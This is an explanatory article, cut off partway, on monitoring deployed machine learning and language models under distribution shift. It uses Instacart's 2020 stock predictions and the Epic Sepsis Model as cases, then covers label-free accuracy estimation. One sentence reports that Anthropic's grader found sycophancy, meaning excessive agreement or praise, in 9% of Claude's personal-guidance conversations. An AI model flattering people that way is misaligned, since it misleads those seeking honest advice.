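# Monitoring deployed language models and traditional machine learning models under distribution shift

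## What monitoring compares, and what can change after deployment

In machine learning, monitoring means measuring how a deployed model behaves. A model is deployed once real users or real decisions depend on its output. Developers build a model by running a training procedure that adjusts a program's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Traditional models give short outputs of a fixed form, such as a category, a probability or a price. A large language model (LLM) takes in text and writes text back, so the same model may summarise a contract, write a computer program and answer a question about a divorce.

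Developers test a model before release on examples they collected earlier. They can learn little from the results about how the model will perform later if its inputs differ from those examples. Engineers call the inputs that a deployed model receives over some period its traffic. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or test the model and the data it receives in use. Shifts can have ordinary causes. Huyen (2022), in notes for a Stanford course on machine learning systems, mentions a competitor changing its prices, a launch in a new region, a celebrity naming a product, and the arrival of winter.

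### Labels, loss and risk

The most direct form of monitoring compares each output with the correct answer, called the label or ground truth, once it is available. For example, Google Maps predicts how long a trip will take, then measures how long it took. Huyen calls the measured time a natural label because the system obtains it during normal operation, without anyone recording it by hand.

A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is, given its label. The simplest loss is 0 when the output and label match and 1 when they differ. An operator can also give some errors a higher loss than others. For example, a spam filter might have a loss of 1 for hiding a genuine message and 0.1 for letting an advertisement through. Risk is the expected loss, meaning the average of loss(f(X), Y) over the traffic at a given time, where f(X) is the model's output for input X and Y is the label. *Prediction-Powered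 Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses these definitions with a loss between 0 and 1. Its benchmark is the "source risk", which is the risk under conditions where the model is known to do well. Monitoring then checks whether the risk in use has risen too far above the source risk.

With the simple 0-or-1 loss, accuracy is one minus the average loss. To compute it, the operator logs every prediction with an identifier and a time, waits for the label, joins the two records and counts the matches. If a spam filter classifies 948 of 1,000 labeled messages correctly, its measured accuracy is 94.8%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. A reading of 94% the following week could therefore be sampling noise. With 10,000 labels, the margin shrinks to less than half a point. US bank regulators, including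 the Federal Reserve, call this kind of comparison "outcomes analysis" in their April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

### When the comparison works

The bookkeeping gives a trustworthy number under four conditions:

1. A label exists independently of the grader. Some fact settles the right answer, whoever does the checking.
2. The label arrives soon enough for the operator to act on it.
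3. The comparison is mechanical, so a program can match output and label without exercising judgement.
4. Labels cover all cases, or a random sample of them.

Four applications, two traditional and two built on LLMs, fare very differently.

| | Spam filter | Loan-default model | LLM writing code that has tests | LLM giving personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent label | Mostly: the recipient decides | Yes: the borrower repays or defaults | Yes, as far as the tests go | None agreed |
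| Arrives soon | Minutes to days | Months to years | Seconds to minutes | Weeks, if ever |
| Mechanical comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All cases or a random sample | No: mainly messages that users correct | No: approved applicants only | Yes, among tasks with tests | No |

Most people never report anything to a spam filter's operator, who has to treat their silence as agreement with the filter. Advertising systems similarly count an advertisement without a click as a failure. Huyen cites a study at Twitter from early 2021 in which most clicks came within five minutes but some came hours later, so a system that waits only briefly records some successes as failures. For spam filters, the gap in feedback is worse in the junk folder, where a genuine message stays mislabelled until somebody happens to look. Operators can address this fairly cheaply by drawing messages at random and having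 people label them.

A lender has no such easy remedy. Default is about as objective as a label can be, but it may take years to appear, and it appears only for people who received a loan. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), one of several papers on this "selective labels problem", warns in its discussion of credit lending that evaluating a model on a population other than the one it will serve can be "highly misleading". If a model wrongly rejects thousands of reliable borrowers, the repayment records do not show the mistake. Lenders try to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) does so with defaults on other credit. More than 90% of the mortgage applicants in its sample had at least one loan product on their credit report, so a default on a car loan, for example, can stand in for default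 on a mortgage that the bank never granted. The car loan default is then a proxy, a quantity measured in place of one that matters but cannot be observed.

When code comes with tests, each attempt can be labeled within minutes, but the label is incomplete. A programmer or the project's maintainers wrote the tests, and a computer runs them on every attempt, but they check only part of what makes code good. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks taken from real open-source projects, on which an agent (an LLM that works through a task in many steps) passes or fails by the project's tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed solutions that had passed and would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and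 had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the figure does not describe a limit on what such systems can do. Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points to tests that are too strict because a contributor wrote them to check one particular change.

The quality of personal advice is hard to monitor. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that a classifier marked about 6% of a sample of conversations with the assistant Claude in March and April 2026 as requests for personal guidance. The company could count one fault, sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise), which its automatic grader found in 9% of those conversations. But it regards what good guidance is and how to measure it as open questions, and transcripts end before the person acts, so they don't show how the advice turned out.

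To find out what happened after people received advice from a language model, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had to run a trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to 20-minute conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, there was no detectable difference in well-being between the two groups. An operator who had surveyed only the people who discussed a problem might well have concluded that the advice helped, because about 75% said they had followed it, and those who did reported a greater improvement in well-being than those who did not. The control group showed the same pattern for suggestions about hobbies. Even a trial like this measures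 only an average difference between groups. It does not provide a correct answer for any single conversation, so operators use proxies such as user ratings or a second language model's evaluations.

The differences in the table do not always match the division between traditional models and LLMs. Machine translation long predates LLMs, but its operators cannot compute accuracy without knowing the correct translations, and many users cannot recognize a wrong one. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves LLMs aside because monitoring is unsolved even for models that predict a diagnosis or a risk score. It describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Conversely, an LLM that reads the total from each invoice can meet all four conditions if the accounts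 department later reconciles every invoice with a payment.

American bank regulators nevertheless set the scope of their 2026 guidance by type of model. It covers traditional models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies involved, announces a request for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. The scope does not depend on whether outcomes are available, since the guidance excludes the invoice reader, which has them, but covers the credit model, which lacks them for rejected applicants.

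### Three sources of change

Suppose the labels are in order and accuracy has dropped. The explanation must lie in the inputs, in the right answers or in the system that responds. A formula keeps them apart. At time t,

R(t) = Σ P_t(x) · P_t(y|x) · loss(f_t(x), y),

where the sum runs over every possible input x and label y. P_t(x) is the share of the traffic that consists of input x. P_t(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer, given x. The two multiplied together give the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X). The last factor contains f_t, the system in service at the time.

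In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. (A covariate is an input variable.) Huyen gives the example of a model that predicts which users of a free product will start paying, with income as one of its inputs. If a marketing campaign brings in richer users, the distribution of incomes changes, but a person with a given income is as likely to pay as before.

Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now has a different right answer. For example, a three-bedroom flat in San Francisco might have sold for $2 million before the COVID-19 pandemic but $1.5 million at its beginning, even though the flat itself had not changed. Someone who searched for "Wuhan" in 2019 probably wanted travel information, but a year later probably did not. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change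 in the economy or in loan policy as a common example.

Label shift is defined using the other way of splitting the joint distribution, P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y). The proportions of the right answers, P(Y), change, while the inputs typical of each answer, P(X|Y), stay the same. Dolin and colleagues give the example of flu season, when more patients have flu but its symptoms stay the same. Label shift usually changes both factors in the first split, P(X) and P(Y|X). In flu season, more patients arrive with a cough, and a given cough is more likely to mean flu. Since changes in these two factors already describe label shift, it isn't a further source of change.

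Real shifts are rarely of only one kind. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a family of changes that includes both covariate and label shift, partly because critics have found that assuming only one or the other is too narrow for common tasks. It also states that without some assumption about the kind of shift, nobody can meaningfully predict the labels in new data, or even their proportions.

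The served system, f_t, can also change. It includes everything that produces the answer. For an LLM, this means the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions placed by the operator before the user's message), the settings, the tools it can call, and the underlying software and hardware. Any of these can change while the users' questions and the correct answers stay the same. Traditional models have this problem too. Huyen attributes a large share of what looks like data shift on monitoring dashboards to internal errors, such as a wrong model version or missing values that the software filled in badly. She also cites a review by two Google engineers of 96 failures in one large machine learning pipeline, 60 of which had causes not directly related to machine learning.

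An operator can check whether the served system has changed by repeatedly sending it the same test inputs and grading the outputs against the same labels. Because the inputs and labels are fixed, a lasting change in the score must come from the system. A single changed reply is weak evidence, because an LLM may give different answers to the same question. This kind of fixed test, called an offline evaluation, cannot detect changes in what users ask or in which answers are right.

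### A change in the mix, worked through

Take a model that answers 95% of easy inputs correctly and 70% of hard ones. At launch, 90% of the traffic is easy. Overall accuracy is

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 70% = 92.5%.

A year later users have grown more ambitious, and only 60% of the traffic is easy:

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 70% = 85%.

Overall accuracy has fallen by 7.5 points, although the model's accuracy on each type of input has not changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same and only their proportions change.

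The operator could have predicted the fall without new labels by reweighting the launch test results. Suppose the test had 1,000 labelled inputs, 900 easy (855 answered correctly) and 100 hard (70 correct). The operator weights each example by the new share of its type divided by the old share, which is 0.60/0.90 = ⅔ for easy inputs and 0.40/0.10 = 4 for hard ones. The weighted number of correct answers is 855 × ⅔ + 70 × 4 = 570 + 280 = 850 out of 1,000, which is the 85% above. The only new information the operator needs is the current share of each type, which can be counted from the logs.

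The method makes the estimate less precise. Because a hundred hard examples now represent 40% of the traffic, the standard error of the estimate (its typical sampling error) grows from about 0.8 points to about 1.9. The method also can't account for types of input that the old test never contained. If the new hard questions are harder than the old ones, the estimate will be too high. Most seriously, the method assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed, an assumption that Dolin and colleagues describe as typically unverifiable without explicit testing.

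The assumption can fail even when the mix stays at its launch value of 90 to 10. If the right answer changes for 10% of the easy inputs, and the model used to get all of that 10% right, accuracy on easy inputs drops from 95% to 85%. Overall accuracy falls to 0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 70% = 83.5%, a larger loss than before. Reweighting still predicts 92.5%, because the mix hasn't changed.

No statistic computed from inputs alone can detect a change that leaves P(X) the same, because the statistic's distribution depends only on P(X). An alarm built on such a statistic will keep going off at its usual false-alarm rate. The same is true of alarms built on the model's outputs or stated confidence, since an unchanged model computes both from the same inputs.

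Some researchers, including Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), propose ways to detect concept drift without labels. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that unsupervised methods in general assume that the inputs and the correct answers often change together, so a change in the inputs can serve as a warning of both. This assumption is often reasonable, but it fails when the correct answers change and the inputs don't.

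Input statistics can also signal a problem when performance has not dropped. If the mix in the example moved from 90/10 to 95/5, accuracy would rise to 93.75%, but a test for changed inputs could still raise an alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore separates harmful shifts from benign ones, which leave performance largely intact and which an operator may reasonably ignore. For the same reason, Dolin and colleagues propose two separate tests. One checks whether the data have changed at all, and the other, which requires labels, checks whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance fixed in advance.

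### What practitioners told NIST

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered complaints about monitoring through three online workshops and a review of 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4, presents the results. The workshops, held in April and May 2025, had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives the total as over 250. The review began with 23 papers and grew through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops and papers by theme.

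They identified six categories of monitoring: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service is consistent), human factors (whether the system is transparent and of good quality for its users), security, compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts on human flourishing.

Comparing outputs with labels is part of monitoring functionality, for which Rao and colleagues list three barriers: missing high-quality ground truth, the difficulty of detecting degradation and drift, and the overhead of tracking performance over long periods. They also identify two gaps, the lack of systematic ways to compare models and the lack of agreed baselines and thresholds. They collect these obstacles from practitioners and papers but do not rank them, and they do not measure how often monitoring fails or which obstacle causes the most harm.

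Participants described a lack of good datasets for measuring performance, and the authors add that without this ground truth, an evaluator often has no reliable reference for deciding whether an LLM's output is correct. However, on delayed and unavailable labels they quote the paper by Dolin and colleagues, which concerns clinical prediction and excludes LLMs. On drift, one participant asked how to detect when a model becomes stale. Others asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, without which evaluators cannot detect a decline even if they have plenty of labels.

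## Instacart's stock predictions in March 2020: monitoring with outcomes

Instacart is an American grocery delivery company. Customers order in an app, and people called shoppers collect the items from other companies' stores and deliver them. Instacart holds no stock of its own, so it uses a traditional machine learning model to predict whether an item will be in stock. *Predictive Inventory Availability* (Rao, Prasad and Stanley, 2019), an Instacart patent application, describes such a model. Its inputs include the item's department, the time of day, and how long ago a shopper last found the item or failed to find it. It outputs the probability that a particular store has the item. If the probability is low, the app can suggest that the customer choose a replacement.

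The shopper then supplies the label by scanning the item into the cart or marking it as not found. For a same-day order, Instacart can compare the prediction with the outcome within hours.

### From 93% to 61%

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Americans began stockpiling toilet paper, hand sanitizer, eggs and cheese. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, an interview with its chief technology officer that spring, puts order volume 500% above the previous year's. Vanian (2020) reported in Fortune's *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that Instacart's predictions of whether items were in stock became increasingly inaccurate from mid-March. A metric the company tracked fell from 93% to 61%, and engineers concluded that they had to retrain the model on newer data.

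Sampling noise cannot explain a 32-point fall from 93%. Suppose the metric is a share of ordered items and each reading is based on 10,000 outcomes. That is a modest number, since Instacart wrote in 2023 that its shoppers scan millions of items a day. At 93%, the standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 10,000), or about 0.26 percentage points, so the fall is about 125 standard errors. The outcomes are not fully independent, because one out-of-stock item affects every customer who ordered it from that store. But even if the 10,000 outcomes carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the fall would still be more than 12 standard errors.

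The 93% could be the found rate, meaning the share of ordered items that shoppers find, or the share of predictions that turned out right, which would require a cut-off to turn each probability into a yes or a no. Vanian describes it once as the accuracy of a metric on how many items shoppers find and once as how often the metric is correct. The interview with Instacart's technology officer favours the found rate, since it mentions "nearly a 30% drop in ordered items being found", although it dates the drop to the beginning of March. Neither source gives a formula.

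The found rate can fall even when the model's predictions are accurate. If the model gives toilet paper a 20% chance of being in stock and customers order it anyway, the found rate falls as predicted. An operator can distinguish model error from emptier stores by comparing the found rate with the average predicted probability for the same items. If shoppers found 61% of items and the model had predicted 93% on average, it was overconfident by 32 percentage points. An average prediction of 61% would mean that the model had adjusted to the emptier stores. *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* (2023) confirms that the gap between predicted availability and outcomes grew, but doesn't state by how much.

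### Retraining on recent data

According to Vanian, the engineers first switched to training the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks. The model would have learned from February records that a store with toilet paper one day usually had some the next. The engineers also scored items every hour instead of every three hours. Scoring means running the trained model on current inputs to get new probabilities, so scoring more often let the probabilities reflect more recent reports from shoppers without changing what the model had learned. Finally, the engineers retuned the model's hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose and training does not adjust.

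The interview with Instacart's technology officer gives slightly different figures, but the changes are in the same direction. The model had looked back 30 days and now looked back one week or even three days, and the team had doubled how often it ran, to once an hour.

By 9 June the found rate had recovered to about 85%. Retraining may not account for all of the recovery. Over the same period, Instacart began hiding items from search results when they were probably out of stock, and it added retailers' purchase limits to the app. Hiding those items raises the found rate even if the predictions are no better. Any easing of the shortages would also have raised it.

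Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine learning director and one of the patent application's inventors, told Vanian that choosing a training period means trading the volume of data against its freshness. A simplified example shows the drawbacks of favoring either one. Shoppers found an item 90% of the time until ten days ago and have found it 50% of the time since. The item is ordered once a day, and the estimate of its availability is a plain average of past outcomes.

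- Over 30 days, the average comes to about (20 × 90% + 10 × 50%) / 30 = 77%, which is 27 points too high. With sampling noise included, the typical error is about 28 points.
- Over 10 days, the average is centred on the correct 50%, but ten outcomes give a standard error of about 16 points.
- Over 3 days, it is also centred on 50%, but the standard error is about 29 points.

The three-day average is therefore no better than the stale one. But for an item with 100 orders a day, the three-day average would have a standard error of only 2.9 points and would pick up the next change sooner. A real model also learns from similar items and other stores, which helps with rarely ordered items, but any single training period will be too long for some items and too short for others.

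Instacart later stopped relying on data from a single period. Its 2023 post *How Instacart Modernized the Prediction of Real Time Availability* describes a model with three parts. The first estimates an item's usual availability, starting from the most local and recent records and widening the search until it has enough observations. For organic bananas, one store's last seven days may be enough, while a rare product may need 180 days of sales from across the country. The second part estimates how far availability over the last half-day to 30 days departs from that baseline. The third uses the latest report on an item and applies only to the items with a report from the previous ten hours, about 1% of the total. According to Shu and Khanna's *Lessons Learned*, the company's real-time system updates availability scores in seconds, compared with a couple of hours for the old one.

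A model still needs a fair number of new outcomes before it adapts to a shock. In the meantime, Instacart's engineers can change the threshold, the lowest probability at which the app still offers an item. Prescott describes in *Instacart's Item Availability Architecture* how the team did this for baby formula alone during a shortage. The company also built a system that recommends such adjustments automatically. In the simplest case, it bases them on the average difference between the found rate and the predicted probability. Prescott wrote in September 2023 that order quality had returned to its pre-pandemic level, but gave no percentages.

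### Items that nobody orders

The Instacart case clearly meets two of the four conditions for a trustworthy comparison, because the labels arrive quickly and a program can match them to the predictions. The quick labels also made the repair possible, since training on the last ten days requires labels from those days. A lender that waits a year to see whether a borrower defaults would not have had complete outcomes for its March 2020 loans until March 2021.

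The label is mostly independent of the model. However, in the patent application by Rao and colleagues, when a shopper reports that an item is missing, the system checks the model's predicted probability that the shopper would find it and, if that is high, prompts the shopper to keep looking. The extra search may correct a mistaken report, but it also lets the prediction affect the label, because shoppers look harder for items with a high predicted probability.

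Instacart's labels do not meet the condition of covering all cases or a random sample, because only ordered items receive them. Instacart estimated that its catalogue had hundreds of times as many items as it received signals from shoppers each day, so most items have few labels or none. The model's own predictions make the gap worse. If the model wrongly predicts that yeast is probably out of stock, the app may hide it, so nobody orders it and no shopper reports the mistake. Because an app that offered only bananas could have an excellent found rate, Instacart weighs that rate against selection, the number of items it shows to customers.

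In March 2020 this blind spot hid little of the problem, because customers were ordering the products that had run out. It would matter more after a recovery, when items are back on the shelves but the model still predicts that they are missing. The remedy is to collect labels that do not depend on orders. The patent application proposes asking shoppers to check items the model is uncertain about. In *Introducing Store View and Second Store Check* (2025), Danker announced that Instacart would pay shoppers to film store shelves so that software could identify what was there. Retailers' own stock records are a poor substitute. Danker cites a study in which as many as 60% of them were inaccurate.

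### A hospital alarm in the same weeks

The pandemic also disrupted the Epic Sepsis Model, a traditional model with much less reliable labels. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

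In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted how many alerts the scores would produce at that threshold, with at most one per patient per day. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Patient numbers fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported getting too many.

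These counts do not show whether the model had become less accurate, which Wong and colleagues did not measure. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and may have warranted more alerts. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) go further and call the alerts spurious, on the grounds that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off, but the letter gives no error rates. The hospital acted on the number of alerts and on what its nurses thought of them, whereas Instacart's engineers could look up what had happened to each order.

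Sepsis labels eventually become available, but the measured accuracy depends heavily on which predictions the evaluator counts. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them, as defined by either of two official sets of criteria. They took the highest score from each stay up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5.

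| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the patient's record and can raise the model's score. The model then appears to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. Leakage may not explain the whole fall, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data about each patient. Still, the alarm would have looked useful to an operator who monitored only the first row, and the last row provides no evidence that it could warn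 doctors of cases they had not already noticed.

A second problem is that an alarm can appear less accurate when it helps patients. Suppose it flags 500 patients, of whom 100 would develop sepsis without treatment, and prompt antibiotics prevent it in 30. The hospital will record 70 correct alerts instead of 100, and the share of correct alerts will drop from 20% to 14%. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), a study of a different alarm, suggests that alerts can change treatment. It reports that mortality fell after a hospital introduced the alarm and that patients were more likely to receive timely antibiotics when nurses passed the alert on to a doctor.

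Acting on an alert can also create a label. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of sepsis that requires both organ failure and a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected when staff have taken a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts staff to do both for a patient with organ failure, the patient can be recorded as having sepsis and the alert counted as correct. The choice of definition is also open to dispute. A University of Michigan account of an earlier evaluation attributes the gap between that evaluation's results and Epic's partly to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis.

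One partial remedy is to run a model silently, producing scores but no alerts, so that its predictions cannot influence treatment. Finlayson and colleagues recommend considering this before a model goes into use in a new setting. Similarly, in the 2026 evaluation, the original Epic model ran in the background at four health systems while a new version issued the alerts. Across 227,091 hospital visits, the new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It still performed better when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before staff appeared to suspect sepsis. In both comparisons, the new version's alerts could still affect the outcomes. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

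## Estimating accuracy without labels: classifiers and language models

A lender that must wait a year to learn who defaulted still has today's applications and the model's predictions for them. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate accuracy from these without waiting for the outcomes. Most are for classifiers, models that choose one category from a fixed list. These methods need labelled examples only from before deployment.

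A classifier assigns a probability to each category and picks the category with the highest one. That probability is its confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, it is right in 70% of the cases where its confidence is 70%. The average confidence of a calibrated classifier equals its accuracy, so an operator could calculate accuracy from the logged confidences alone. But a classifier calibrated on old data is rarely calibrated on shifted data. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that average confidence overestimated the accuracy of image classifiers on new kinds of images.

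### Average thresholded confidence

Guillory and colleagues proposed a correction called the difference of confidences. It estimates accuracy on the new data by taking the accuracy on the old data and subtracting the drop in average confidence from old to new. This works even if the model is overconfident, as long as it is equally overconfident on both.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced a different method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). The confidence threshold is set so that the share of labelled validation cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of new cases above the same threshold.

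Suppose the validation data consist of ten cases with these confidences:

0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55.

The model got eight of them right, so eight should lie above the threshold, which puts it between 0.60 and 0.70, say at 0.65. After deployment, ten new cases have these confidences:

0.96, 0.91, 0.84, 0.75, 0.68, 0.62, 0.58, 0.54, 0.50, 0.42.

Five of them are above 0.65, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%. Average confidence on the new cases is 68%, which is the second method's estimate. Average confidence on the validation cases was 82.3%, so the difference of confidences is 14.3 points. Subtracting that from the validation accuracy of 80% gives a third estimate of 65.7%. Ten cases are far too few for real use, but the three methods can disagree just as much on ten thousand, and the scores don't show which of them is right.

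ATC does not assume that the eight cases above the threshold are the eight that the model got right. For any threshold,

accuracy = share above − share above but wrong + share below but right.

The last two terms cancel on the validation data because of how the threshold was chosen, and the estimate is correct on new data only if they still cancel.

Garg and colleagues tested this on image and text classifiers, using labels from the shifted data only to score the estimates. The image tests included ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Some shifts were synthetic, such as blur and noise, while others came from collecting the pictures again or in a different way. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points, after a standard recalibration on the old data. ATC here uses the entropy of the model's probabilities (a measure of how spread out they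 are) instead of the highest probability.

| Data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, synthetic shifts | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Non-living objects, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| Non-living objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

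ATC did best in every row, but its error ranges from under 1 point to 18 points. In the last row, the new data contained kinds of object missing from the training data, although they belonged to the same broad categories. For example, a model might learn "vehicle" from cars and lorries and then be tested on trams. An operator could detect a fall from 92.5% to 85%, as in the earlier example of a changing mix, with the first row's error but not with the last row's.

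Guillory and colleagues also tested a stronger version of their method, which learns from labelled examples of other shifts how much accuracy falls for a given fall in confidence. They fitted it on synthetic corruptions and tested it on natural shifts, where it cut the prediction error by about 46% compared with the alternatives they tested. However, the method needs labelled examples of shifts that resemble the next one. When Garg and colleagues fitted it on familiar kinds of animal and applied it to new kinds, its error fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of only 10.2 points without any such fitting.

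Confidence alone can also be a poor guide to accuracy. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that identifies 200 bird species on 95 corrupted versions of its test set. Average confidence, ATC and the difference of confidences each explained only 30% to 35% of the variation in accuracy across these versions. A measure that combined confidence with how evenly the predictions were spread across species explained 99%, because a failing classifier tends to concentrate its predictions in a few categories. But predictions also become concentrated when one category becomes more common, as flu does in winter. The measure worked under moderate imbalance, but the paper describes severe imbalance as a limitation.

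### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Inputs alone cannot reveal a change that leaves them as they were, and even when they have visibly changed, they do not determine the accuracy. The argument has four premises:

1. A label-free method receives the model, the old labelled data and the new unlabelled inputs. Everything else it uses, such as the model's confidence, it computes from these.
2. Two worlds can agree on all of this and differ in the right answers to the new inputs.
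3. The method receives the same information in both worlds, so it gives the same estimate in both.
4. The model's outputs are also the same in both worlds, so its accuracy can differ between them.

The estimate is therefore wrong in at least one of the worlds. If the two accuracies are 20 points apart, the estimate is off by at least 10 points in one of the worlds. More unlabelled data does not help, because the argument holds even with an unlimited amount.

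The two worlds can both be realistic. Suppose a clinic's model predicts flu for every patient with a cough and no flu for everyone else. Among 1,000 past patients, 200 had flu, and 180 of them coughed. Of the 800 without flu, 160 coughed. The model was right about the 180 patients with both flu and a cough and the 640 with neither, which is 820 patients, or 82%. This month, 550 out of 1,000 patients have a cough, up from 340.

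- Perhaps the clinic has advertised a service for people with coughs, and a patient with a cough is as likely to have flu as before. This is covariate shift. The model is right about 550 × 180/340 ≈ 291 patients with a cough and 450 × 640/660 ≈ 436 without, so its accuracy has fallen to about 73%.
- Perhaps it is flu season, and flu causes a cough as often as before. This is label shift. The number of coughs implies that 500 patients have flu, of whom 450 cough, while 400 of the 500 others do not. The model's accuracy has risen to 85%.

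The unlabelled records are the same in both cases. An operator who assumes the wrong case will misestimate accuracy by 12 points and be mistaken about whether the model got better or worse. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, accuracy on new data can be determined only when the assumptions about the shift, together with the old data and the new inputs, leave one possible P(Y|X).

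Which assumption is plausible depends on where the labels come from. Assuming covariate shift is reasonable when the input determines the label. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if the camera is worse, and an arithmetic problem has the same answer whoever asks it. Even then, the old data must cover the kinds of input found in the new data. Assuming label shift is reasonable when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Neither assumption is safe when people change their behaviour or an institution changes its rules. For example, when shelves emptied in March 2020, an accuracy estimate based on the confidence scores of a model like Instacart's, which predicts whether groceries are in stock, could have stayed high while the model's actual accuracy fell.

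ATC assumes that confident mistakes and unconfident correct predictions remain equally common, rather than assuming covariate or label shift. This assumption is harder to judge from knowledge of the application than either of those. Garg and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a classifier relies on one feature that really indicates the category and another that merely tends to accompany it. ATC remains exact if only the second feature's reliability changes. It can overestimate accuracy if the range of the first feature shrinks, because this removes some correct predictions made with low confidence but leaves the confident mistakes they used to offset.

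One response is to use evidence from outside the model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for relying only on the evaluated model, whose predictions the shift may bias, and adds guidance from a second, more general model. This can expose mistakes that the second model does not share, but the argument above still applies because the second model also gives the same outputs in both worlds.

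### An alarm based on disagreement

An operator may not need an estimate of accuracy if an alarm goes off when accuracy falls, but it is difficult to make the alarm ignore harmless shifts. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). Its premise is that many different models could have fitted the training data about equally well. These models agree on inputs for which the training data determined the answer and disagree on the rest, where the deployed model's answer depends partly on chance.

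D3M has three stages:

1. **Train.** The last layer of the neural network learns a probability distribution over its output scores instead of a single set of scores. Drawing from this distribution gives the predictions of an alternative version of the model, and averaging over it gives the deployed model's own predictions.
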